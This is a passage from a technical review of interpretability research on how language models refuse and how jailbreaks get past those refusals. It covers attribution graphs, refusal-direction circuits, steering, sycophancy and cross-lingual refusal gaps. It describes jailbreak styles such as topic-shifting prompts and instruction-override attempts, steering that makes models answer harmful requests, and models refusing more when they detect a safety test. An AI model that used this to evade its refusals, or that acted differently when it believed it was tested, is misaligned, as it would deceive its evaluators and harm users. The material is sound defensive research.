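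After matching nodes by cosine similarity, with the cut-off of 0.5, the software sorts them into those that the jailbreak kept, those it suppressed and those it newly activated. A suppressed node is one whose activation fell by more than half. The overall difference between the graphs is the graph deviation:

```
deviation = 1 − 2 × matched nodes / (nodes in graph 1 + nodes in graph 2)
```

If one graph has 40 nodes, the other has 60, and 30 nodes in each are matched, the deviation is 1 − 60/100, or 0.4. It is 0 when every node has a match and 1 when none does.

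Path rerouting measures changes in the connections. The software takes the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph. For each path, it calculates

```
rerouting = |strength in jailbreak graph − strength in harmless graph|
            / strength in harmless graph
```

and then averages the results. For example, a path with edges of 2, 0.5 and 3 has a strength of 3, their product. If the last edge falls to 1 in the jailbreak graph, the strength falls to 1 and the path's rerouting is 0.67.

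### One correlation from four successes

Four of the 30 jailbreak attempts succeeded. The table gives the correlation between each measure and success, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| Suppressed nodes | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |
| Newly active nodes | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
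| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |

Only rerouting has a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. If rerouting were unrelated to success, a correlation this strong would occur about 1% of the time. Testing four measures makes a chance finding more likely, so a simple correction multiplies the p-value by four, to 0.04, which is just below the limit. Wagle and colleagues also compared two kinds of three-node pattern, and counting those as further measures would raise the corrected value to 0.06, above the limit.

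The paper states that only the interval for rerouting excludes zero. In its table, the intervals for deviation and suppression also exclude zero, although their p-values are far from significant. With so few successes, neither the intervals nor the p-values are very reliable.

The result also depends heavily on how each reply was labelled. The researchers looked for refusal language in the model's output and, according to a footnote, generated only ten tokens. Two of the four successful replies had openings that could have led to a refusal, although the researchers report that both went on to technical content. If the success with the highest rerouting score had counted as a refusal, the correlation would have been about 0.32, with a p-value of about 0.09.

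All 16 of the more direct attempts failed, including those that told the model to ignore its instructions or play a character without rules. The successes came from prompts that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Among 11 prompts of this kind, the four successes had rerouting scores of 0.88 or more, and the seven failures had scores of 0.67 or less. If rerouting scores were unrelated to success, the chance that the four successes would have the four highest scores would be 1 in 330.

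Wagle and colleagues therefore propose a cut-off of 0.8, which classifies all 11 prompts correctly. But they chose it after seeing these results, and they added one of the successes to the group after their sorting rule had put it in another category. The cut-off fails on the full set of 30 pairs. Those scores have a mean of 0.641 and a standard deviation of 0.457, which is possible only if at least one failed attempt outside the group scored above 0.9.

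Each pair also compares a harmless request with a jailbreak, so a difference between the graphs could come from the harmful content, the topic or the wording. Comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones only partly solves this, because the requests differ across the 30 attempts. Two successful jailbreaks were about rocket propellants and the collapse of buildings, which are also ordinary engineering subjects. The model may have answered them because they seemed acceptable, whether or not the jailbreak wording had any effect.

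Wagle and colleagues have one comparison that partly controls for the prompt's subject. Two of the topic-changing prompts concerned explosives, and the one that succeeded had a rerouting score of 1.49, compared with 0.63 for the one that failed. A stronger test would use many versions of the same harmful request, including some the model answered and some it refused.

### What rerouting measures

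The software follows only paths from the harmless prompt's graph, so it can't detect a switch to a new path, even though the name suggests one. Under the formula, a path that weakens or disappears scores at most 1. To score higher, a path must more than double in strength or change sign.

Three of the four successful jailbreaks had average scores above 1, so they must have greatly strengthened, or reversed, some of the paths that the harmless prompt already used. Nobody identified which paths, if any, belonged to a safety mechanism, so the scores don't establish Wagle and colleagues' interpretation that successful jailbreaks bypass safety mechanisms while leaving them active.

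Some other apparent changes in graph shape may come from the software. The researchers say they kept up to 80 edges per node, but three of their example graphs have exactly 80 edges in total, which suggests that the limit applied to the whole graph. In one failed jailbreak, they interpret an unchanged total of 80 edges, spread over fewer nodes, as a sign that the model concentrated its computation. But a limit on the whole graph would give any two sufficiently large graphs 80 edges each.

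Wagle and colleagues ran a second experiment with 500 more pairs, in which 42 jailbreaks succeeded. It could have been a much better test, but the harmless prompt and the jailbreak in each pair were about unrelated subjects, so their graphs had almost nothing in common. Graph deviation was between 0.87 and 0.98 for every pair, which left little variation that could predict success, and rerouting was always exactly zero.

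The researchers explain that the software compares only paths found in both graphs and returns zero when there are none. The published formula would instead give a score of 1 to a path that had disappeared. Because the researchers used the same software for the original 30 pairs, it presumably ignored any paths that those jailbreaks had removed completely, which are arguably the clearest cases of rerouting.

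They also repeated the original analysis with graphs covering layers 0 to 15. The correlation between rerouting and success fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258). The rerouting scores from the shallow and deep graphs were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.059 across the same 30 pairs.

Wagle and colleagues blame this on poor transcoders in the added layers, and maintain that the original result stands because the transcoders for layers 0 to 5 were reliable. But they measured that the transcoder for layer 3 explains only 21% of the variation in the MLP's output and the one for layer 5 explains 44%, the two lowest figures in the model. Since edges connect only neighbouring layers, every path from layer 2 to layer 4 passes through layer 3. If poor transcoders make the deeper result unreliable, they also cast doubt on the original one.

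The main graphs may also cover the wrong layers. They stop at around layer 5, but in the earlier patching study of the same model, most of the information about harm on a formatting token came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10.

### Why ablation did not restore refusals

For each successful jailbreak, Wagle and colleagues set the three most strongly activated new features to zero. If those features had caused the jailbreak to succeed, the model should have refused. It did not refuse in any of the four cases.

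The researchers offer several explanations. The three features accounted for only about 15% of the new features' total activation, so the others may have been enough to produce the same answer. Related features may also have become more active after the ablation, as backup features seem to help restore refusals in Gemma. The researchers mention preliminary evidence for this but do not show it. Finally, the graph may not have captured the real causes of the model's behaviour.

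They also acknowledge that a strongly active feature may have little effect on the output. *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a feature's influence in the attribution graph was a better guide to whether it causes refusals than its activation strength.

The first explanation does not fit one of the four jailbreaks, which had only three newly active features. Ablating the top three should have removed all of them, but the model still did not refuse. Either the new features were unimportant in that case or the graph left out the ones that mattered.

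The experiment also did not test whether rerouting, the only measure that correlated with success, causes jailbreaks to succeed. The researchers ablated new features instead of changing the paths they had measured, and they did not try restoring suppressed features. The correlation, which is the main finding, could therefore come from something else about the prompts.

No experiment supports the abstract's claim of improved robustness, and the paper's introduction acknowledges that the interventions failed. The claim about several models is also unsupported, because all the jailbreak experiments used Llama 2. The other model, Pythia-6.9B, appears only in a comparison of transcoder quality.

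### Graphs of correct and incorrect reasoning

Researchers can run a larger test in mathematics because they can often check answers automatically. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solve problems step by step. They built a graph for each step and trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the step was correct.

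The data included about 291,000 steps from three tasks: true-or-false logic, arithmetic and school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection. For logic and arithmetic, the researchers kept only steps where a program and a larger language model agreed on whether the step was correct. For the word problems, they relied on the language model alone. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can calculate correctly with a wrong number.

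Their transcoders had 131,072 features per layer, 32 times as many as the vector has entries. The classifier used three kinds of information from each graph:

- Overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's confidence in its next token.
- The activation and influence of individual nodes, and how many features were active in each layer.
- The shape of the connections, including how densely connected the graph was, whether a few nodes acted as hubs, and how long the paths were from the prompt to the output.

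Each score below is the percentage chance that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Task | Incorrect steps | Graph classifier | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Word problems | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 |

Zhao and colleagues compared their classifier with ten alternatives based on the model's output probabilities or internal activations. The best alternative on each task was not trained on labelled steps, so the graph classifier had an advantage over it. Only two alternatives, both probes, were trained on labelled steps, and they scored only 53 to 56. The probes received activations averaged over a whole step, which may have hidden a signal present at only one or two tokens.

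Even with its high score on arithmetic, the classifier would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the incorrect steps, it would have to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, about 120 would be wrong. The classifier would catch 114 and also flag about 3,660 correct steps. Successful jailbreaks are probably rare in ordinary use too, so a detector for them would have the same problem.

The shape of the connections contributed least to the result. Removing the shape measurements lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 90.9, compared with 89.6 without the overall statistics and 88.3 without the information about individual nodes. Shape may still carry signal, since the three kinds of information overlap, but the classifier could do nearly as well without it.

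### Whether the error signal transfers

A classifier trained on one task often failed on another. The one trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on word problems, lower than the best alternative that needed no training. The one trained on logic scored 44.4 on word problems, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on word problems, close to the classifiers trained on each task alone, but only 65.2 on logic.

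If graphs of jailbreaks behave similarly, a detector trained on one kind of jailbreak may miss another. A detector could also learn to recognise the subject of a request instead of the failure. Testing it on kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data would help reveal both problems.

Zhao and colleagues built their main graphs at the last token of each step, when any mistake was already in the text, so these graphs may partly reflect the model's response to a strange number it had just written. To address this, they also built graphs at the last token before each step. With these graphs, the arithmetic score fell to 86.0 and the logic score to 68.7, while the score for word problems hardly changed, at 70.3. Much of the signal therefore existed before the model wrote the mistake, which makes it more plausible that the graphs capture something about the cause of the mistake.

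The researchers also corrected two mistakes by intervening on the model's features. In the first, the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7 in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The classifier flagged this step, and its most informative measurements showed an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced the activation to a feature associated with multiplication in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the second, they amplified a multiplication feature, and the model changed its answer for −(5 + 4 × 9) from −42 to the correct −41.

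These results are better than the four failed ablations in Llama 2, but they are only two chosen examples, and the researchers do not report what happened when they changed random features. The results also depended on knowing what the features represented. A measure such as density or path length might suggest that something is wrong but does not identify which feature to change.

The method takes too much computation for routine monitoring because it requires a transcoder for every layer and a new graph for every step. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes an approach that needs less computation and measures the shape of a graph built from the model's attention patterns. Extracting the attention adds about 15 milliseconds to a 118-millisecond run, and calculating the shape takes about 7 milliseconds per step. These graphs use the attention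 patterns that attribution graphs hold fixed, but they do not break the computation down into features.

### Other kinds of failure

Graph shape also differed between correct and incorrect answers when models answered questions from documents. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters a set of retrieved passages for each question. They compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones from each of three collections of questions. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections on average, and depended less on a single hub. A second model, Qwen3, showed a similar pattern.

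These graphs combine all the features at each token into one node, so they show how information moved between tokens but not which concepts were involved. The correct and incorrect answers also came from different questions. Harder questions might produce both more mistakes and differently shaped graphs, in which case the shape would partly reflect the question's difficulty. The same concern applies to jailbreaks, since some harmful requests are easier to disguise than others.

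Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, compared two possible tokens in the same answer instead of comparing different questions. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and software tool use. For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the model went wrong and a better token it could have chosen. They then traced the difference between the two tokens' logits, using a method that does not need transcoders.

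They kept a case only if substituting the better token led the model to a correct answer. Between 17% and 41% of the failures passed this and the other checks, depending on the test. The resulting graphs were informative for only some failures, and no single measure of their structure separated the failures into clear groups.

The substitution check would also be useful for jailbreaks. A researcher could find the first token where a reply turns towards harmful compliance, replace it with one that begins a refusal, and see whether the model goes on to refuse. If it does, the difference between those two tokens is a sound target for a graph. If the model returns to the harmful answer, a graph of that one choice would miss much of what keeps it complying.

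## Circuits before and after the refusal direction in Qwen2.5

In the Llama 2 study, ablating the features identified in the graphs did not make the model refuse. Steering along the refusal direction, by contrast, reliably changes whether a model refuses, but the model may use a different mechanism without steering.

In September 2026, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu looked for connections before and after the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. They calculated the direction at layer 15 by subtracting averages in the usual way. The coordinate is a single number that measures how much of the direction is in the residual stream at each token. A reconstruction circuit is a set of earlier connections that restores the coordinate after the researchers disrupt it, and a transmission circuit is a set of later connections that carries a change in the direction through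 to the model's words.

This graph is coarser than an attribution graph. Its nodes are the outputs of attention and MLP components, and an edge is what one component adds to the input of a later one. Without a transcoder, the graph has no error nodes, but its nodes also have no readable labels. Each circuit summarises many prompts instead of one, and attention patterns can change during the tests.

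### Scoring the edges

The researchers measure an edge's importance by comparing a clean run, which shows the behaviour, with a corrupted run, in which they have disrupted it. The direct test is to patch the edge's value from the corrupted run into the clean run and see how much the output changes. But the part of the graph before layer 15 has 260,956 edges, too many to test one by one.

A faster method estimates all the results from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a component's input changes, so multiplying it by the difference between the two runs estimates the effect of the patch. But an estimate from a single gradient can be wrong. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with an edge's value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. If the value is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers the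 output by 1, but the estimated effect is zero because the gradient at 3 is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solve this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs. Their method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

```
score = (clean value − corrupted value) · (average gradient between the runs)
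```

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use five points. In the example, these would be 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, close to the true effect of 1.

The researchers then choose edges by score. The highest-scoring edges can include some that lead nowhere, so for some circuits they keep only edges on complete paths from the source to the target. They call these circuits connected.

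### What a circuit preserves and what is lost without it

The scores are estimates, so the researchers test each circuit with two more runs. In one, they corrupt every edge except the circuit's, which keep their clean values. In the other, they corrupt only the circuit's edges.

```
F = (result with only the circuit clean − corrupted result) / (clean result − corrupted result)
N = (clean result − result with only the circuit corrupted) / (clean result − corrupted result)
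```

F is the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves on its own. N is the share that the model loses without the circuit. For example, if a refusal score is 5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, the difference is 8. If the score is 4.2 with only the circuit clean, it has risen 7.2 from the corrupted score, so F is 7.2/8, or 90%. If the score is 1 with only the circuit corrupted, it has fallen 4 from the clean score, so N is 4/8, or 50%. This circuit could produce most of the refusal by itself, but the rest of the model could still produce half of it. A circuit with a low F and a high N is necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient.

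Following Hanna and colleagues, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if F is at least 85%.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

For the reconstruction circuit, the clean run was a normal response to a harmful request. The corrupted run used the same request with the refusal direction removed at every layer. On 64 requests not used to find the circuit, removing the direction lowered the average refusal score from 4.9 to −12.6. The score is the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusal, so 4.9 corresponds to a 99% chance.

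A connected circuit of 699 edges (0.27% of the total) was enough to rebuild the coordinate at layer 15, with an F of 98.84% and an N of 93.90%.

This circuit is very small, but its 699 edges only had to restore what removing the direction took away. Much of what the model computes about the request remains after the removal, so these edges are not the full path from harmful words to the refusal direction.

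The researchers also tested whether restoring the coordinate alone could bring back a refusal. They used a separate set of the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, which did not have to be connected. Ablating this set lowered the refusal score to −9.7. With the edges still ablated, the researchers restored the normal coordinate at layer 15 for every prompt token. The score rose to 4.1, recovering 94.2% of the loss (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%).

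Restoring the whole residual stream at layer 15 necessarily recovered 100%, because later layers receive the prompt only through that stream. Nearly all the refusal signal lost in the ablation could therefore return through one number per token. But this test measured only the start of the reply. In a separate test of full replies, the model refused 95% of requests with the 3,000 edges clean and 20% with them ablated, compared with 94% normally.

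### Carrying the effect of steering

For the transmission circuit, the researchers compared a run steered against refusal with an unsteered run on the same request. They searched for the circuit on 64 requests where steering had turned a refusal into an answer, then tested it on 64 others. A connected circuit of 8,000 of the 194,117 later edges (4.1%) had an F of 87.05% and an N of 99.69%. Results for the full replies were similar.

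| Edges that could carry the steering effect | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 98.4% |
| All | 3.1% |
| Only the 8,000-edge circuit | 9.4% |
| Only a random circuit | 98.4% |
| All except the 8,000-edge circuit | 98.4% |
| All except a random circuit | 7.8% |

The circuit clearly carries the steering effect, but the researchers do not claim that it also produces normal refusals. Showing this would require finding a circuit for normal refusals and checking whether each circuit can replace the other.

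They compared two ways of finding a circuit for the whole path from the prompt to the start of a refusal, again removing the direction in the corrupted run. The two-stage method joined the 699-edge circuit to a newly found circuit after layer 15. The direct method searched the whole path at once and took the highest-scoring edges.

| Edges | F, two-stage | F, direct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
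| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

In full replies, the refusal rate was 91% with the largest two-stage circuit and 52% with the direct circuit of the same size. The rate was normally 98%, and it was 31% with the refusal direction removed. A connected direct circuit needed 21,605 edges to reach a similar F of 86.5%.

Layer 15 is therefore a useful place to divide the search. But the two-stage circuit passes on the whole residual stream at that layer, so its success does not show that refusal depends on the direction alone. Removing the direction also left 31% of refusals in this test but none in another with only 16 requests. This difference is too large to be explained by chance.

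### Sycophancy as a contrast

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu repeated much of the analysis for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked the model the same questions with an instruction to be sycophantic and with an instruction not to be. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100.

Steering against a sycophancy direction at layer 20 also worked well, lowering the average score from 80.2 to 38.7. When the effect could pass through only a connected circuit of 2,998 edges, the score was 39.4, compared with 79.7 for a random circuit. Taken alone, these results might suggest that sycophancy, like refusal, depends mostly on one direction.

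To check this, the researchers ran the model with the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of the layer-20 state with values from the matching non-sycophantic runs. They measured how much of the difference in the model's preference for sycophantic answers this removed.

| Part replaced at layer 20 | Difference removed |
|---|---|
| The coordinate along the direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except the coordinate | 48.5% |
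| The whole state | 80.8% |

The direction affects sycophancy, but it accounts for less than a third of the difference that the instructions produce. The first two figures need not add up to the third, because they come from separate interventions. Replacing the whole state accounts for less than 100% of the difference, probably because the researchers replaced it only in the reply, so the original instruction in the prompt could still affect the model.

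The size of the circuit also depended heavily on the corruption. When the corrupted run changed only the coordinate, a connected circuit of 14,656 edges reached an F of 77%. When it changed the instruction instead, a circuit from the input to the coordinate had 200,000 edges and an F of 83%. A circuit of 9,776 edges from the instruction to the answer had an F of only 17% but an N of 101%, so the answer depended on these edges but also on many others. Raising F to 77% took about 100,000 edges.

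The 699-edge refusal circuit came from the narrower kind of corruption, which left the request unchanged. Replacing each harmful request with a harmless one would be the closest match to changing the instruction, and might produce a much larger circuit. The contrast between the compact refusal circuit and the diffuse sycophancy circuit could therefore partly reflect how the researchers corrupted the runs.

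The wording of the prompts also affects which circuit is found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for circuits behind simple tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. An improved scoring method made circuits more stable across new sentences from the same template, but the differences between templates remained. If the same is true of refusals, a circuit found on one set of harmful requests may not apply to requests with a different form.

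### Different steering vectors, similar circuits

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested whether different ways of steering refusal use the same circuit. They compared three steering vectors in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion): the usual difference between averages, one trained on example responses, and one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

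The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared at least about 90% of the smaller circuit's edges. Circuits that overlap can still do different things, so Cheng and colleagues also swapped them. A circuit found with one vector still carried most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10%.

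The three vectors were not fully independent, however. The researchers applied them all at the same layer and used the averaged vector to generate the harmful answers on which they trained the other two. Some of the overlap could come from these shared choices. The circuits also all describe steering, so we can't infer much from their similarity about whether the model uses them in normal refusals.

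Cheng and colleagues then tested the role of attention, adding Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters to the models they studied. Freezing the attention scores at their unsteered levels reduced the effectiveness of steering by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the value vectors, which contain the information an attention head takes from each token, reduced it by 64%.

The steering method helps explain why this seems to conflict with Claude's multiple-choice answers, where a refusal feature worked by redirecting attention. Researchers steer by adding the same vector at every token. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so its weighted average of these identical vectors is the same vector whatever the weights are. Apart from some rescaling, the head therefore picks up the steering signal wherever it attends. In a normal refusal, the evidence of harm is in particular words, so attention to those words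 could matter much more.

### Which components write the direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (October 2026), Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues studied which attention and MLP components contribute to the refusal direction. They removed the direction from the outputs of selected components in four open models, rather than from the whole residual stream. Intervening on 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer reproduced 88% to 101% of the usual effect.

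As a check, they intervened on only the remaining components. Gemma 2 and Phi-4 Mini still gave almost no harmful answers, which suggests the selected components were the important ones. Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers to 18% and 35% of harmful requests, so in those models the remaining components also carry some of the refusal signal.

The selected components accounted for 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. This fits the earlier description of many components adding to a single total. The largest individual contributions came from attention, while a few MLPs in Qwen3 4B contributed in the opposite direction.

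The 28% to 48% share is not comparable to the 0.27% of edges in Qwen2.5, because one component can have thousands of edges and the studies measured different effects. Siu and colleagues do not claim to have found the smallest possible set. Breaking ties differently during their search produced other sets, though these shared a core of 8 to 12 components.

### Control without use

In practice, steering can work through an unnatural route. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. The first copies the input but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is always 0. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. If the output is twice the second unit plus the third, an input of 1 gives an output of 1.

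We now patch in values from a run with an input of 3, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The first unit differs between the runs by 2 and the second by 0, so the patch raises each of them by 1. The second unit is now 1, which adds 2 to the output and makes it 3, the same result as patching the third unit. The patch worked through a unit that the network never uses, even though the result makes it look as if the network stores the input along this direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that this illusion is less likely in the residual stream, where researchers measure refusal directions.

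Steering in the residual stream is also problematic, because researchers often use vectors much larger than the natural changes in the model's state. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that their effective steering vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural change on a past-tense task in a Qwen model, and 26 times as large on a translation task in a Llama model. Steering at the natural size did very little.

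*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a steered internal state almost never exactly matches one that a prompt could produce. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. However, the proof concerns exact matches, and slightly different states can lead to the same reply.

Training a direction can also exaggerate its importance. In one example from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), patching a trained direction in a small Qwen model moved the model's answer three times as far as patching the entire state that contained the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to training that rewards larger effects. The same concern applies to refusal directions found by optimisation, but less to the coordinate in Qwen2.5, which came from averages and recovered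 slightly less than the whole state did.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, avoid such extreme interventions by setting features to values that occur on ordinary prompts. They studied a feature in Gemma 2 that is more active on names the model does not recognise. Strongly steering this feature raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But setting it at the last token of the name to a high value within its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pushing it far beyond that range at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

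They also swapped the feature's values between matched questions about familiar and unfamiliar names. Copying the value from an unfamiliar name to a familiar one reproduced 12% of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. The feature can control the behaviour, but there is little evidence that the model relies on it.

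The refusal direction did better. When Che and Li set it to its average value for refused prompts, at one layer and one token, refusals rose by 29 points. Setting it to its average for answered prompts lowered refusals by only 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. At its natural strength, the direction can therefore cause refusals from a single layer and token, but removing it there leaves most refusals intact, probably because other layers and tokens carry the same signal.

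## The same harmful request in English and in Indian languages

Most of the studies so far used requests in English. Translating a harmful request gives another kind of matched pair, in which the meaning stays roughly the same but nearly every token changes. Models often refuse the English version and answer the translation. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for the cause inside Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages.

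Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model with 19 layers. In every layer except the first, a router sends each token to six of 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, and an additional shared expert processes every token. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)*, 2.4 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters are active at a time. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

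### Refusal rates by language

Kompella and Mahajan report that a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages. They do not report how often the first, Sarvam-30B, refuses in each language.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) gives fuller figures for three models without experts. Each cell below shows the percentage of 572 harmful requests that the model refused, then the percentage of 500 harmless requests that it refused. Sinhala is spoken in Sri Lanka and Amharic in Ethiopia.

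| Language | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| Hindi | 66.3 / 3.4 | 92.7 / 1.4 | 67.0 / 1.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |

The gap between English and Hindi is about 5 percentage points in Gemma and more than 20 in the other two models. Qwen refused harmful requests in Amharic slightly less often than harmless ones.

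The way researchers test a model can also affect the gap. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, told four models that they were taking a safety test. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 points in five Indian languages and by 10.6 in English. Tests that a model can detect may therefore understate the gap in ordinary use.

### Failing to detect harm or failing to act on it

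A model might answer the Hindi version of a harmful request because it fails to detect the harm. In that case, harmful and harmless requests in Hindi should look much the same inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) favoured this explanation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They found that refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, but models often separated harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English.

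Alternatively, the model might detect the harm but fail to refuse. Its internal state should then differ between harmful and harmless requests even when the model answers both, and the English and Hindi runs should diverge only in later layers. Aziz and colleagues argue for this explanation, as do Kompella and Mahajan.

The model may also detect the harm, but with a signal too weak to trigger a refusal. Some models may not understand the request at all. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10% to 48% of those in four lower-resource languages.

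### A nearly shared harm direction

Kompella and Mahajan calculated a harm direction for each language as the usual difference between harmful and harmless averages. At layer 11, the cosine similarity was about 0.90 between the English direction and those for the Indian languages, and about 0.95 among the Indian languages. The model's state also carried the least information about language at layer 11. A simple classifier identified the language 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing.

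The directions are similar, but the signal is weaker in the Indian languages. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the difference between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Multiplying the Indian-language lengths by the cosine similarity of 0.90 gives the part that lies along the English direction, which is 53% to 60% of the English signal. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap is not a detection failure, but given these figures, weaker detection could still be part of the cause.

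Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in their three models. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along the harm direction than those in high-resource languages, though usually still above harmless requests. A model that refuses only requests above a fixed score would fail to refuse many of the harmful ones in low-resource languages.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless requests in such tests are too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. They trained classifiers on a Qwen2.5 model's internal states for English requests, then measured how often a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one in other languages. With clearly harmless requests, the rate was close to 100% in both Hindi and Telugu. With harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, it fell to 93.1% in Hindi and 79.1%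 in Telugu, but stayed at 99.7% in English. Poor translation probably isn't the whole explanation, because the rate fell by only about 2 points for Vietnamese translations of similar measured quality.

Kompella and Mahajan use matched pairs, which makes their test less vulnerable to this objection. But they don't report how accurately the harm direction separates the pairs in each language, and averages can be very similar even when individual requests overlap a lot.

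The shared direction may also depend on how much training a model has had in a language. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B* describes Indian languages as a major focus of the model's training. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied four African languages in general-purpose models and found that harmful requests mostly kept less than 10% of the English signal. But they report these figures for one layer, and the signal can appear at a different layer. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found almost no similarity between the English direction and the one for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, at layer 30 of a Qwen2.5 model. The two were most similar around layers 35 to 40.

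### Steering before the decision

Kompella and Mahajan tested whether the harm direction affects refusals by adding it at layer 10 each time Sarvam-30B generated a token. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%), but only 4% of harmless requests. When they added a random direction of the same size instead, the model refused about 13% of the harmful requests.

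In a separate comparison of layers, steering worked in 93% of cases at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Whether the model refuses or answers therefore seems to be determined around layers 11 and 12.

These results show that the later layers can produce refusals in Indian languages when the harm signal is strong enough, so detection and refusal are not completely disconnected. They don't show that the model detected harm adequately without steering. If the original signal was too weak, steering would also restore refusals by strengthening it. The added vector was about 27% as long as the model's normal state.

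Adding the direction for a single step raised the estimated probability of a refusal word about fivefold at layer 10, but the gain had disappeared by the output. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that a refusal builds up over many generated tokens. However, the test may have measured the wrong position. Without steering, the log-probability of a refusal word at the output was about −38, a probability of effectively zero, probably because the model begins with its reasoning. A test at the start of the final answer would be more informative.

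### Where the languages part

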